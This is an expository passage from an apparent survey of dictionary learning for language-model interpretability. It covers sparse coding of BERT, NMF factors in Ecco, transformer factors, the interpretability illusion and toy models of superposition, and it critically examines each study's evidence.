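The best combination scores 6.5 points higher than the worst. Berend attributes 5 of those points to the specialised models and 1.5 to sparsity, but the split depends on which change is made first. If the sparse method comes first, it adds 4.1 points and the specialised models then add only 2.4. The two improvements overlap, perhaps because both correct some of the same errors. The lowest score, 62.0, is Berend's own baseline. The strongest earlier system in his comparison scored 65.7, so his best combination improved on previous work by 2.8 points.

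The English dictionary is useful for a Hungarian model that someone else trained mostly because of the map, since the dense centroids also transferred through it, with an average of 67.0. The dense method again used plain averages rather than PMI, so the multilingual results don't separate the effect of sparsity from that of PMI either.

### From image models to GPT-2

Alammar's work builds on vision research. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to summarise what GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, detects in a given picture. The network runs the same detectors at every position in the image, so one layer can produce tens of thousands of activations, too many to look through. The researchers arranged the activations in a matrix of positions by detectors and used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to reduce them to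 a few groups.

NMF approximates a matrix of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices. It suits GoogLeNet because ReLU keeps the network's activations from being negative. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the non-negativity restriction makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations, but in their experience it also made the groups more independent and meaningful. They calculated new groups for each image and warned that one image's groups would not work well on another.

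*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) describes a software library that applies NMF to language models, with tokens in place of image positions. Alammar had already shown the method in an interactive online article in 2020. The library records the activations of MLP neurons while a model reads or writes a passage, then uses NMF to look for groups of neurons that are active together. An invented example with four neurons and four tokens shows the idea.

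| Neuron | she | ran | he | fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors (Alammar's term for dictionary elements) reproduce this table exactly. The first has weights of 1, 2, 0 and 1 on the four neurons and is active on "she" with strength 2 and on "he" with strength 1. The second has weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and is active on "ran" with strength 3 and on "fell" with strength 1. A person would call the first a pronoun factor and the second a verb factor. Neuron 4 belongs to both, so the method can divide a polysemantic neuron's activity between factors.

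NMF finds these factors by starting from random values and alternately updating strengths and weights, as dictionary learning does with coefficients and elements, but it keeps every entry at or above zero. This constraint produces zeros without an L1 penalty, because no factor can subtract what another has added. If the pronoun factor were active on "ran", it would give neurons 1 and 2 activity they don't have, and no other factor could remove it.

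The code in Ecco's *NMF* documentation defaults to ten factors and allows up to 500 iterations. GPT-2's activation function, which is smoother than ReLU, can give slightly negative values, and Ecco replaces these with zero before factorizing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations.

### Ten factors for thousands of neurons

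Alammar's published example uses a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* and the neurons of a model's first layer. One of the ten factors was active mostly on pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which he took as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to a token's position.

That is plausible, because GPT-2 adds information about position to every token before the first layer. But one passage isn't enough to confirm it. If the text changes subject halfway through, neurons that respond to the subject will also produce one factor for the first half and another for the second. Repeating the analysis of the same neurons on a different passage, or on the same sentences in another order, would distinguish the two explanations.

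Ecco can also factorise all layers together. DistilGPT-2, a reduced version of GPT-2 with six layers, has 18,432 neurons, so the activations for a 100-token passage fill a table of about 1.8 million numbers. Storing ten factors takes about 185,000 numbers, a tenth as many, so the method compresses the activations, as PCA does. An overcomplete dictionary for these neurons would have more than 18,432 elements. It could not be learned from one such passage, because 100 factors, one for each token, already reproduce the activations perfectly. Ecco's code therefore caps the number of factors at the number of tokens.

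With only ten factors, NMF is bound to pick up whatever accounts for the most activity across the passage, such as position or a common class of words. A feature that is active on just one or two tokens contributes little to the total error, so NMF will usually leave it out or merge it with something else. But superposition requires features to be rare, so a ten-factor summary is least informative about the features that dictionary learning was later used to find, even if the pronoun factor looks clear.

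Alammar wrote that visualization can help build intuitions, but that researchers should then form hypotheses they can test and falsify. He was following Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had criticised interpretability research in 2020 for relying on intuition. Alammar did not measure how many factors a person could interpret, or test whether changing a group of neurons would change the model's output.

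The numbers in Alammar's paper come from a separate experiment, in which he trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech directly from the activation vectors of a 12-layer BERT. The best layer reached 94.9%, slightly above the highest of Berend's four sparse scores. The test sentences differed, and the classifiers could partly memorise which tag goes with each word, since they also did fairly well when Alammar assigned the tags at random. Even so, dense vectors evidently contain this information in a form a simple trained classifier can use. Much of Berend's gain on parts of speech may therefore reflect how weak a centroid is as a classifier.

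### The return of matrix factorization in 2025

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, returned to factorising MLP neurons, using semi-non-negative matrix factorization, which doesn't require removing negative values. Only the coefficients must be zero or positive, as in the sparse coding used by Berend and by Yun and colleagues. Berend's penalty limits the number of elements per token, whereas Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons per element by keeping the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values in each element and setting the rest to zero. This leaves about 30 of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer.

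Their algorithm also alternates and updates the elements by least squares, but its coefficient update is new. It multiplies each coefficient by the square root of a ratio, whose numerator sums the terms that increase the coefficient and whose denominator sums the terms that decrease it. Both sums are nonnegative, so the coefficients never become negative. From a random start, the algorithm took about 3,300 rounds on average for the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

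Unlike Alammar, Shafran and colleagues fitted the elements to a large set of texts and tested them on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, described the texts on which an element was most active, then wrote five sentences that suited the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the elements matched the first five better than the neutral five. On this test, the elements did about as well as, or better than, publicly available sparse autoencoders for Llama and for Google's Gemma 2. They also beat autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same data with the same number of elements.

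They also tested whether the elements affect what a model writes. They gave the model the opening "I think that", amplified one element, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The factorization beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama, the combined rating averaged between 0.10 and 0.45, even with the best of several amplification strengths for each element.

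A further experiment, on GPT-2 Large, tested groups of neurons for the days of the week. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven groups raised the model's next-token scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons found in only one day's group raised the score for that day and lowered the scores for nearly all the others. Alammar had called for this kind of test, which could have shown a claim about a group of neurons to be false.

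The comparison with sparse autoencoders is less conclusive. The steering test used 100 elements from the factorization and a random 100 from each of the public autoencoders, which were much larger and had been trained on the MLP's output rather than its neurons. The autoencoders trained on equal terms had only 100 units for thousands of neurons, although sparse autoencoders normally have more units than inputs. Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 elements, so their method, like Ecco, compresses the activations. They leave open whether it would work with thousands of elements, and in late 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes systematic large-scale comparisons as limited.

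## Transformer factors in BERT: Yun and colleagues, 2021

Berend had fed BERT's coefficients to a classifier, and Alammar had computed a few new factors for each passage. Yun and colleagues wanted one fixed dictionary for BERT whose elements, which they called transformer factors, a person could look up and read. Their group included Yann LeCun, as well as Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, who had named the dictionary elements of GloVe word vectors two years earlier. They presented the work at a workshop in June 2021.

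### The complaint about probes

The standard way to find out what BERT represents was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something like each word's part of speech from the output of one layer while BERT stays fixed. Alammar's part-of-speech classifiers were probes. If a probe succeeds, the layer's output must contain the information used for the prediction.

Yun and colleagues made three criticisms of probing, drawn from a 2020 survey of BERT research by Anna Rogers and colleagues. Most probing tasks are so simple that a good score is little evidence of what the model can do. Experimenters can also only use a probe to confirm a structure they thought of beforehand. Finally, it is hard to tell from probes where in the network the information first appears.

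Dictionary learning is a natural answer to the second complaint because it uses no labels. If BERT has a direction for something no linguist would have listed, dictionary learning might still learn an element for it. In response to the third complaint, the group designed the method to follow one element through the whole network.

### One dictionary for all layers

Because sublayers add to the residual stream, the output of layer 8 still contains what layer 2 added. Yun and colleagues reasoned that the same dictionary elements should therefore work for every layer. They pooled 768-dimensional activation vectors from different layers of BERT-base and learned a single dictionary from them, with sparse, non-negative coefficients. An element's coefficients at layers 2 and 8 then refer to the same direction. With a separate dictionary for each layer, comparing coefficients across layers would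 first require matching the dictionaries' elements. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that this matching is not easy to automate, and give this as a reason for training one sparse autoencoder on all layers.

The argument from addition is incomplete because BERT normalizes the running total after every addition. Later layers therefore rescale what earlier ones added, and a typical vector at layer 10 may differ considerably from one at layer 2. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, warns that such shifts with depth will greatly affect what a shared dictionary learns.

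Training alternated between the usual two steps, on batches of 200 vectors:

1. With the dictionary fixed, FISTA finds the coefficients. Yun and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27, without saying what made it the best.
2. With the coefficients fixed, the dictionary takes a single step toward a smaller reconstruction error. The method estimates the curvature of the error separately for each entry and scales the step to suit, which speeds up convergence. No element may become longer than one.

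They repeated this 200,000 times, for a total of 40 million vectors, counting repeats. It took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

The second step also corrects for word frequency, since a random batch contains far more copies of "the" than of "plankton". To give every word in the vocabulary the same influence on the dictionary, it multiplies each vector's squared error by 1/f, where f is the word's frequency. If "the" occurs 50,000 times and "plankton" 50 times, one "plankton" counts as much as a thousand copies of "the". Zhang and colleagues had let common words dominate in 2019, and later suspected that this had produced some of their unreadable elements.

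The formula in the paper instead multiplies the coefficients by 1/√f and leaves the vectors alone, which would require the dictionary to rebuild full-size vectors from shrunken coefficients. This looks like a notation error. credwood, who adapted the code for GPT-style models, reports in an informal note, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, that the code weights the error itself.

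Credwood also noticed that the code collects vectors from every other layer, which fits the even-numbered layers in the published results. Credwood found too that the "sentences" are chunks of text cut by length, so they start and stop mid-sentence. The formatting of the printed excerpts suggests that the text is WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles.

### An unstated size

Yun and colleagues don't state how many elements their dictionary has in either version of the paper. They write only that the number is "typically" larger than the number of dimensions, which would mean more than 768. The highest-numbered element they discuss is 322. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes the use of sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, calls Yun and colleagues' dictionary "non-overcomplete" but doesn't give a figure either.

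If that description is right, the dictionary had at most 768 elements for all layers combined. If BERT represents more features than that, some of them could not have their own element, however well the training went.

### Importance scores

To name an element, the group took the 1,000 activation vectors at each layer on which its coefficient was largest, each from a different chunk of text, and read some of the contexts. They had first tried the same thing with the 768 raw coordinates and found nothing meaningful.

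The average of those 1,000 coefficients is what they call the importance score. For element c at layer l,

I(c, l) = (the sum of the 1,000 largest coefficients of c at layer l) / 1,000

Plotting an element's score against the layer gives a curve. Yun and colleagues call an element low-level if its curve peaks in the early layers, and mid-level or high-level if it peaks after layer 6. Low-level elements usually stand for one meaning of a word. Mid-level elements respond to patterns within a phrase or sentence, and high-level elements respond to patterns that extend over a longer passage. Mid-level and high-level elements have similar curves, so the researchers separated them by hand. The raw coordinates gave curves with no particular shape.

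Most of the curves are fairly smooth. Yun and colleagues took this to mean that once BERT computes something in an early layer, it carries the result through to the last layer with gradually declining weight. Normalization would produce such a decline, because whatever the later layers add reduces the share of what was there before. But the importance score cannot establish that anything is carried forward, because the 1,000 tokens used to compute it may differ from layer to layer. For example, an element could have a coefficient of 6 on 1,000 tokens at layer 4 only, on another 1,000 at layer 6 only, and on a third 1,000 at layer 8 only. Its score would be 6 at all three layers, even though none of these tokens has the element at more than one layer.

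Lawson and colleagues found something close to this. They expected units of their all-layer autoencoder to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, most units were active at several layers, but for any one token a unit was often active at a single layer, which varied from token to token. The variance over layers was about a hundred times greater when they combined many tokens than when they looked at one. Their models were GPT-style and their autoencoder allowed exactly 32 active units per vector, so BERT with iterative sparse coding might behave differently. They also found more persistence in larger models. Still, testing whether information persists requires following the same tokens through the layers.

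### "Left" and other words

Yun and colleagues followed one word, "left", across layers. The strongest tokens for element 30 are all "left". At layer 0, the input to the first layer, these include uses of the word for someone who left his family, the left wing of a party and a left hand. This is expected, because the vector at that point contains only the word and its position. By layer 2 most of the top tokens are the verb, and by layer 4 all of them are.

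To measure this, the group used the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which people have labelled every word with its part of speech. They compared sentences where "left" is a verb with sentences where it is something else. At layer 0, the average coefficient on element 30 was the same for both. At layer 2 it was higher for the verb, and at layer 4 the gap was wide enough for a single threshold to separate nearly all the cases. They then fitted a logistic regression, which amounts to choosing that threshold, and compared it with two part-of-speech taggers. Precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of verbs found, and F1 combines the two.

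| Classifier for "left" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Element 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Yun and colleagues were struck that one coefficient did better than two classifiers trained on labelled data. The comparison was slightly uneven, because their logistic regression also learned from labelled examples and only had to deal with "left", while a tagger has to handle every word. They also don't give the number of sentences. If there were 300 verbs among them, 0.2 points of F1 would be about one error. The result is better read as a tie, which is still impressive because dictionary learning found the direction without labels. The test is also a probe on a part-of-speech task, the kind of test the group had called too simple.

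The test supports a slightly different name for element 30 from the one Yun and colleagues chose, "leaving, exiting". The fifteen excerpts printed for layer 4 include a man who "left everything to his son", a government that "had left thousands unemployed", and a story left unfinished, none of which involves exiting. The element seems to respond to "left" as a form of the verb "leave", whatever the sense, and the Brown labels can confirm only that.

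Some of the other low-level names fit less well. Element 33 is supposed to be the noun "light", in the sense of the natural agent that makes things visible. In the workshop version, Yun and colleagues concede that one excerpt, about a light-brown Volkswagen, is "a rare exception", but the full list of fifteen has at least six more exceptions. Three are figures of speech such as "in a sympathetic light", two concern a toy manufacturer called Early Light, and one is about a light-industrial building. Element 16 is supposed to be "park" as a personal name. Its list includes a man called Park and his family, but also Central Park Zoo, *South Park* and a theme park. These two elements could just as well stand for the words "light" and "park" in general, with only a partial preference for one meaning.

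The excerpts for element 47 include "tree", "plant" and "grass", so it groups several words by topic instead of disambiguating a single word.

### Patterns within a sentence

Yun and colleagues wrote down a pattern for each of ten mid-level elements, then checked what percentage of the element's 200 strongest contexts fit the pattern at each of four layers.

| Element | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
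|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | unit conversion in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| 42 | something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86 | consecutive years, as in football seasons | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | a person's career followed by their name | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
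| 184 | institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| 193 | time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 195 | list of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | US place in the form "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

On average, the fit rises from 44% at layer 4 to 80% at layer 6 and 93% at layer 10. Element 13 is the sort of discovery the group hoped for, because few people designing a probe would have thought to test whether BERT recognizes "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)".

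The element's strongest contexts are different in earlier layers, though. At layer 4 they have parentheses after football divisions and journal volumes, and at layer 6 many have an actor's name after a film role. Yun and colleagues interpret this as the model detecting the pattern in stages, with the parentheses and numbers first and the conversion later. But because the layers share a dictionary, the same direction could also stand for different things at different depths. They could have distinguished these explanations by tracking the element's coefficient on genuine unit conversions from layer to layer. If the early layers were building up to the conversion, the coefficient should already be above zero at layers 4 and 6.

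The percentages also don't account for how common each pattern is in ordinary text. Unit conversions are rare, so element 13's 95.5% is very unlikely to be chance. "Something unfortunate happened" describes much more of Wikipedia. The excerpts for element 42 include a broken foot, the attacks of September 11 and a street with a crime problem, and a random set of biographies and war histories would fit the description fairly often too. The percentages also don't measure how many unit conversions element 13 misses.

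The examples are not fully independent. Of the fifteen excerpts for "African names", four repeat a passage already on the list, cut at a slightly different point, and six mention Mwanga, a figure in the story of one jazz album. The chunks evidently overlap, so 200 contexts may come from well under 200 passages.

Some names are also broader than the evidence for them. Yun and colleagues call element 99 "past tense", but in all fifteen excerpts a critic, publication or company ranks, reviews or releases something, as in "Rolling Stone ranked" and "Columbia Records released". These top excerpts alone can't show whether the element is active on all past-tense verbs and strongest on these, or is inactive on phrases like "she walked home".

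### Rewriting a sentence

Yun and colleagues used altered text to test element 35, which they call "consecutive adjectives". They took one of its top excerpts, a review of an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", changed it in several ways, and recorded the element's coefficient on one word at layer 8.

| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
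| Other positive adjectives ("delightful, lively, exciting, interesting") | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives ("unfortunate, heartbroken, annoying, boring") | 8.2 |
| A new sentence praising a book as "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three of the four adjectives replaced by an unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
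| An unrelated sentence about balloons in a battle | 0.0 |

This is the best test in the paper because it could have contradicted Yun and colleagues, but the results mostly supported them. The coefficient was nearly as high on a sentence they made up as on the original, and it was zero on the unrelated sentence.

Yun and colleagues conclude that the closer a sentence is to the pattern, the higher the coefficient. But the version with four neutral adjectives in a row scores 6.2, while the one with only "thrilling" left before the "and" scores 7.8, even though the first is a better example of consecutive adjectives. Opinion seems to affect the coefficient as much as grammar does. Every sentence that scores above zero is also a quotation from a review, and the balloon sentence is not. (An earlier version of the table described it as a random sentence with a quotation mark, but it has none.)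 So the element may respond to critics giving their opinion, especially in lists. Adding a sentence like "The soil was damp, dark, sandy and cold", which lists adjectives but isn't from a review, would have helped test this.

### Longer passages and LIME

A mid-level pattern fits within a phrase, but a high-level one may depend on words fifty tokens away. Yun and colleagues used LIME to find which words an element depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016 as a method for explaining the output of any model.

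LIME makes many copies of a passage and replaces random tokens in each with the unknown-word marker. Every copy goes through BERT and then through sparse coding, which gives the element's coefficient at the position of interest. A ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, then predicts this coefficient from which tokens were left unreplaced in each copy. A token's weight in the regression is its saliency. If the coefficient tends to drop when "born" is missing, "born" gets a large positive weight.

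The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each copy's weight is the cosine similarity between two lists of ones and zeros, one for the copy and one for the intact passage, which equals the square root of the share of tokens left. A copy with a quarter of its tokens therefore gets a weight of 0.5. After the first fit, the method keeps only the tokens with the largest fitted weights and fits again. Some tokens get negative weights, meaning that the coefficient rises when they are removed, and the group found these hard to interpret.

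Element 322, at layer 10, responds to the opening of a biography. Its excerpts introduce Gary Cooper, Stanley Kubrick, Babe Ruth and several less famous people, and the saliency falls on dates of birth, names, family relations and careers. Yun and colleagues conclude that BERT combines these mid-level details into a high-level pattern. The crude way they cut the text supports their conclusion, because several chunks run across the boundary between two articles. One passes from the rules for trout fishing to the birth of a West Virginia politician, and another from superconductivity to Babe Ruth. The element is strong in these chunks too, so it probably doesn't track only the general subject of a passage.

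Yun and colleagues call element 297 a repetition detector. One of its top passages contains the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice, and another mentions a class of airline passengers three times. They suggest that BERT detects two or more nearly identical vectors at layer 10 "without caring what they are", which would be much more abstract than responding to particular words. But the printed passages are long, and an encyclopedia article of that length nearly always repeats the name of its subject. Other passages on the list repeat little more than a character's name. A convincing test would be to reword the second occurrence of a repeated phrase and see whether the coefficient falls.

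LIME can't replace that test because its model is linear. Suppose a coefficient is 4 when both copies of a phrase are present and 0 otherwise. If the masking removes each copy half the time, an ordinary linear fit with a constant term gives each copy a weight of 2. It gives the same weights if each copy independently contributes 2. The element detects repetition only in the first case, but the saliency maps would be identical.

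### Missing measurements

Yun and colleagues name 24 elements in print, which they chose themselves. In the workshop version, they acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and refer readers to a public website with many more elements, which is more than most papers of the time offered. But the website only resolves this concern if somebody goes through it and counts how many elements can be named. Yun and colleagues don't give that figure, though Zhang and colleagues had estimated it for their word factors.

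Yun and colleagues also don't report how accurately the dictionary reconstructs BERT's vectors, or how many elements it uses for each. Without the first number, nobody can tell how much of the activation vector the named elements account for. A dictionary could have excellent elements and still miss the part of the vector that the next layer depends on. Lawson and colleagues report that, for their smallest model, the autoencoder left 9.7% of the variance unexplained, and the model's prediction loss rose by 0.57 when the reconstruction replaced the real vector.

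Yun and colleagues also did not change an activation vector along one of the elements to see whether BERT's predictions changed. Zhang and colleagues had done the equivalent for word vectors when they added "female" to "king". Element 30 shows that the distinction between verb and non-verb can be read from the activations at layer 4, but not whether later layers read it from that direction.

A comparison with an untrained network would also have been useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports readable units in untrained networks, so such units alone don't show that a network has learned anything. Elements for single words would be the least surprising to find in an untrained BERT, since each word enters it with its own vector. The progress of "left" from layer 0 to layer 4 would be much harder to explain that way.

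### The interpretability illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021), is the most direct challenge to naming elements by their top examples. They passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT-base. For each sentence, they kept the final-layer vector of a marker token that BERT uses to represent the whole input. They then picked a coordinate of this vector, which they call a neuron, and read the ten sentences with the highest values.

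The top sentences for coordinate 221 in a set of Quora questions all asked about the meaning of a song. Those in one set of Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and those in a collection of novels described people taking documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these datasets would have been confident about what the coordinate represented, but their explanation would not have fit the other two.

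To find out how common this is, the researchers mixed top-ten lists for 25 coordinates with top-ten lists for 33 random directions and 29 sets of random sentences. The annotators did not know which sentences were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the coordinate lists, 82% of the random-direction lists and 14% of the random sets. Random directions, which should have no particular meaning, therefore looked as meaningful as coordinates. An average coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

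Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the geometry of the data. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. For example, in two dimensions, one dataset might have song questions at (5, 3) and recipes at (1, 4), while another has battles at (5, −3) and rivers at (1, −4). The sentences with the highest first coordinate would then all be about songs in one dataset and battles in the other, although the coordinate represents neither topic. The annotators' imagination also contributed, since some found patterns far more often than others.

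They still found evidence that some directions in BERT are meaningful. For every coordinate, they sorted the sentences into five groups by value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one dataset, this happened for 23 to 30% of coordinate-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than would do so in all four by chance. Some directions therefore keep their association across different kinds of text, but a top-ten list from one dataset is a poor way to find them.

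The 82% figure doesn't carry over directly to dictionary elements. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with whole-sentence vectors from the last layer and left individual tokens for future work, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there too. A sparse coefficient also differs from a projection, because every vector has some projection on a random direction, but an element gets a coefficient above zero only if it helps rebuild the vector better than the other elements do. Yun and colleagues also checked 200 contexts for some elements, which is a stricter test than checking ten.

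The same mechanism applies here. Yun and colleagues mention earlier work showing that BERT's vectors for one word form separate clusters according to context. A direction that happens to point at such a cluster will have one word in one sense as its top examples, even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere. The two papers also report different findings about raw coordinates. Yun and colleagues saw nothing meaningful in them, while the Google annotators, who did not know they were looking at coordinates, found patterns in four out of five. Both may be right, since the vectors were different, but the disagreement shows why people who judge whether the elements are readable and the coordinates aren't should not know which is which.

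Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. Element 30 meets this standard because Yun and colleagues found it in one body of text and tested it on the Brown corpus. Element 35 partly meets it, on the basis of one invented sentence. For the other 22 elements that Yun and colleagues name, all the published evidence comes from the text in which they found the pattern.

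## How Toy Models of Superposition turned interpretation into a recovery problem

Yun and colleagues could show that element 30 separates the verb "left" from other uses of the word, but not that BERT represents the distinction along that direction, because nobody has a list of BERT's features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022). They trained networks so small and artificial that they knew every feature beforehand.

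Earlier researchers had also run experiments with known answers. Olshausen and Field, for example, built artificial images from components they had chosen, but they also decided how the components combined. Elhage and colleagues supplied only the features and let training assign each one a direction, so they could see whether a network would store more features than it had dimensions.

### A network with an answer key

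The input to the network is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, which Elhage and colleagues call the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the activation vector h, not x. The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. If features 1 and 3 have values of 0.5 and 0.2 and the rest are zero, then h = 0.5W₁ + 0.2W₃. This is the dictionary learning equation without the error term, with W as the dictionary and the feature values as the coefficients.

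Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger weight on the features the experimenters set as more important. In the trained W, a column of length near zero belongs to a feature that the network has dropped, and the angles between the other columns show which features overlap.

Without the ReLU, the network does much the same as PCA, storing the m most important features at right angles and dropping the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. The last column below gives the probability that at least two of the five features are active at once.

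| Sparsity | What the network stores | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
| 80% | the four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions | 26% |
| 90% | all five, as a pentagon | 8% |

Opposite directions work because the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with one dimension and two features that are either on or off. With the directions 1 and −1, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is on, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct. If both are on, they cancel and both outputs are 0. When each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting zero for the other gives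 an error of p. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 and 0.1, so sharing the dimension gives a much smaller error. The ReLU is essential, since the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature at any p.

Features are harder to recover from the pentagon because some of the overlaps are positive. Suppose the five directions have length one and only the first feature is active, at full strength. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative values but not the two of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those, but it also lowers the correct output, and longer directions can make up for that. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength is recovered almost exactly, but one at half strength comes out at about 0.27 instead of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found a milder version of this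 in their trained pentagons, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

A larger network, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, gave essentially the same results. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results.

The network does not always store each input feature separately. If two features tend to be active together and there is room for only one, the network stores their combination, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found that two important features that are often active can end up on nearly the same direction even when they are independent. No method could then recover them separately from h. The results of a recovery test should therefore be checked against W, not just against the list of input features.

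### Finding the values when the directions are known

Elhage and colleagues compared their network with compressed sensing, a field of signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. In the toy network, the measurements are the m entries of h. Reconstruction is normally impossible because infinitely many lists fit the same measurements, but it becomes possible if most of the numbers are zero. *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) showed that a suitable signal can be reconstructed exactly from an incomplete sample of its frequencies by choosing the signal that fits the sample and has the smallest sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) obtained very accurate reconstructions from a small number of random measurements.

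If at most k of the n features are active, the number of measurements needed is roughly

m ≥ C k log(n/k)

where C is a constant. With 10 active features out of 10,000, k log(n/k) is about 69. With 10 out of 100,000 it is about 92, so ten times as many features need only a third more dimensions.

In this comparison, superposition needs almost no extra dimensions to represent more features because k is held fixed. In the toy networks, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features also raises the average number of active ones. Elhage and colleagues worked out that the maximum number of features then grows only in proportion to m. The maximum per dimension depends on sparsity, and raising sparsity from 99% to 99.9% increases it about sevenfold.

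The directions must also ensure that no two different lists with at most k active features produce the same h, a basic requirement that Hillar and Sommer (2011) state in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* The pentagon meets this requirement for one active feature, since no two of its directions lie on the same line, but not for two. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at 0.3, they produce the same vector as feature 1 at 0.79 with feature 3 at 0.49. The L1 sum is 0.6 for the neighbours and 1.27 for the other pair, so minimising it returns the neighbours even when the other pair was active.

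The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the features are read out. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k². Solving an optimization problem for each vector can reduce this to k, apart from logarithmic factors. Elhage and colleagues accordingly describe their network, which reads features out with one matrix and a ReLU, as much less powerful than compressed sensing. A sparse autoencoder's one-pass encoder has the same form and the same weakness. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this weakness remains even when the dictionary is fixed and known.

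### Finding the directions as well

Someone studying a language model doesn't know W, so they face the harder problem of dictionary learning.

The pentagon suggests why this might be possible. At 90% sparsity, 59% of the inputs have no active feature and produce h = 0, and 33% have exactly one. About four fifths of the non-zero activation vectors therefore lie on one of five lines running out from the center, and the five directions would be obvious in a plot. At lower sparsity more points fall between the lines, and with all features active all the time the lines disappear. Nobody can plot a space with hundreds of dimensions, but an algorithm that favors sparse coefficients searches for the same lines.

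Accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to find the five features. If coefficients can be positive or negative, any two perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, even though at least one of those directions matches none of the features. Signed coefficients would also let one dictionary element represent two features that point in opposite directions, so the two would be counted as one.

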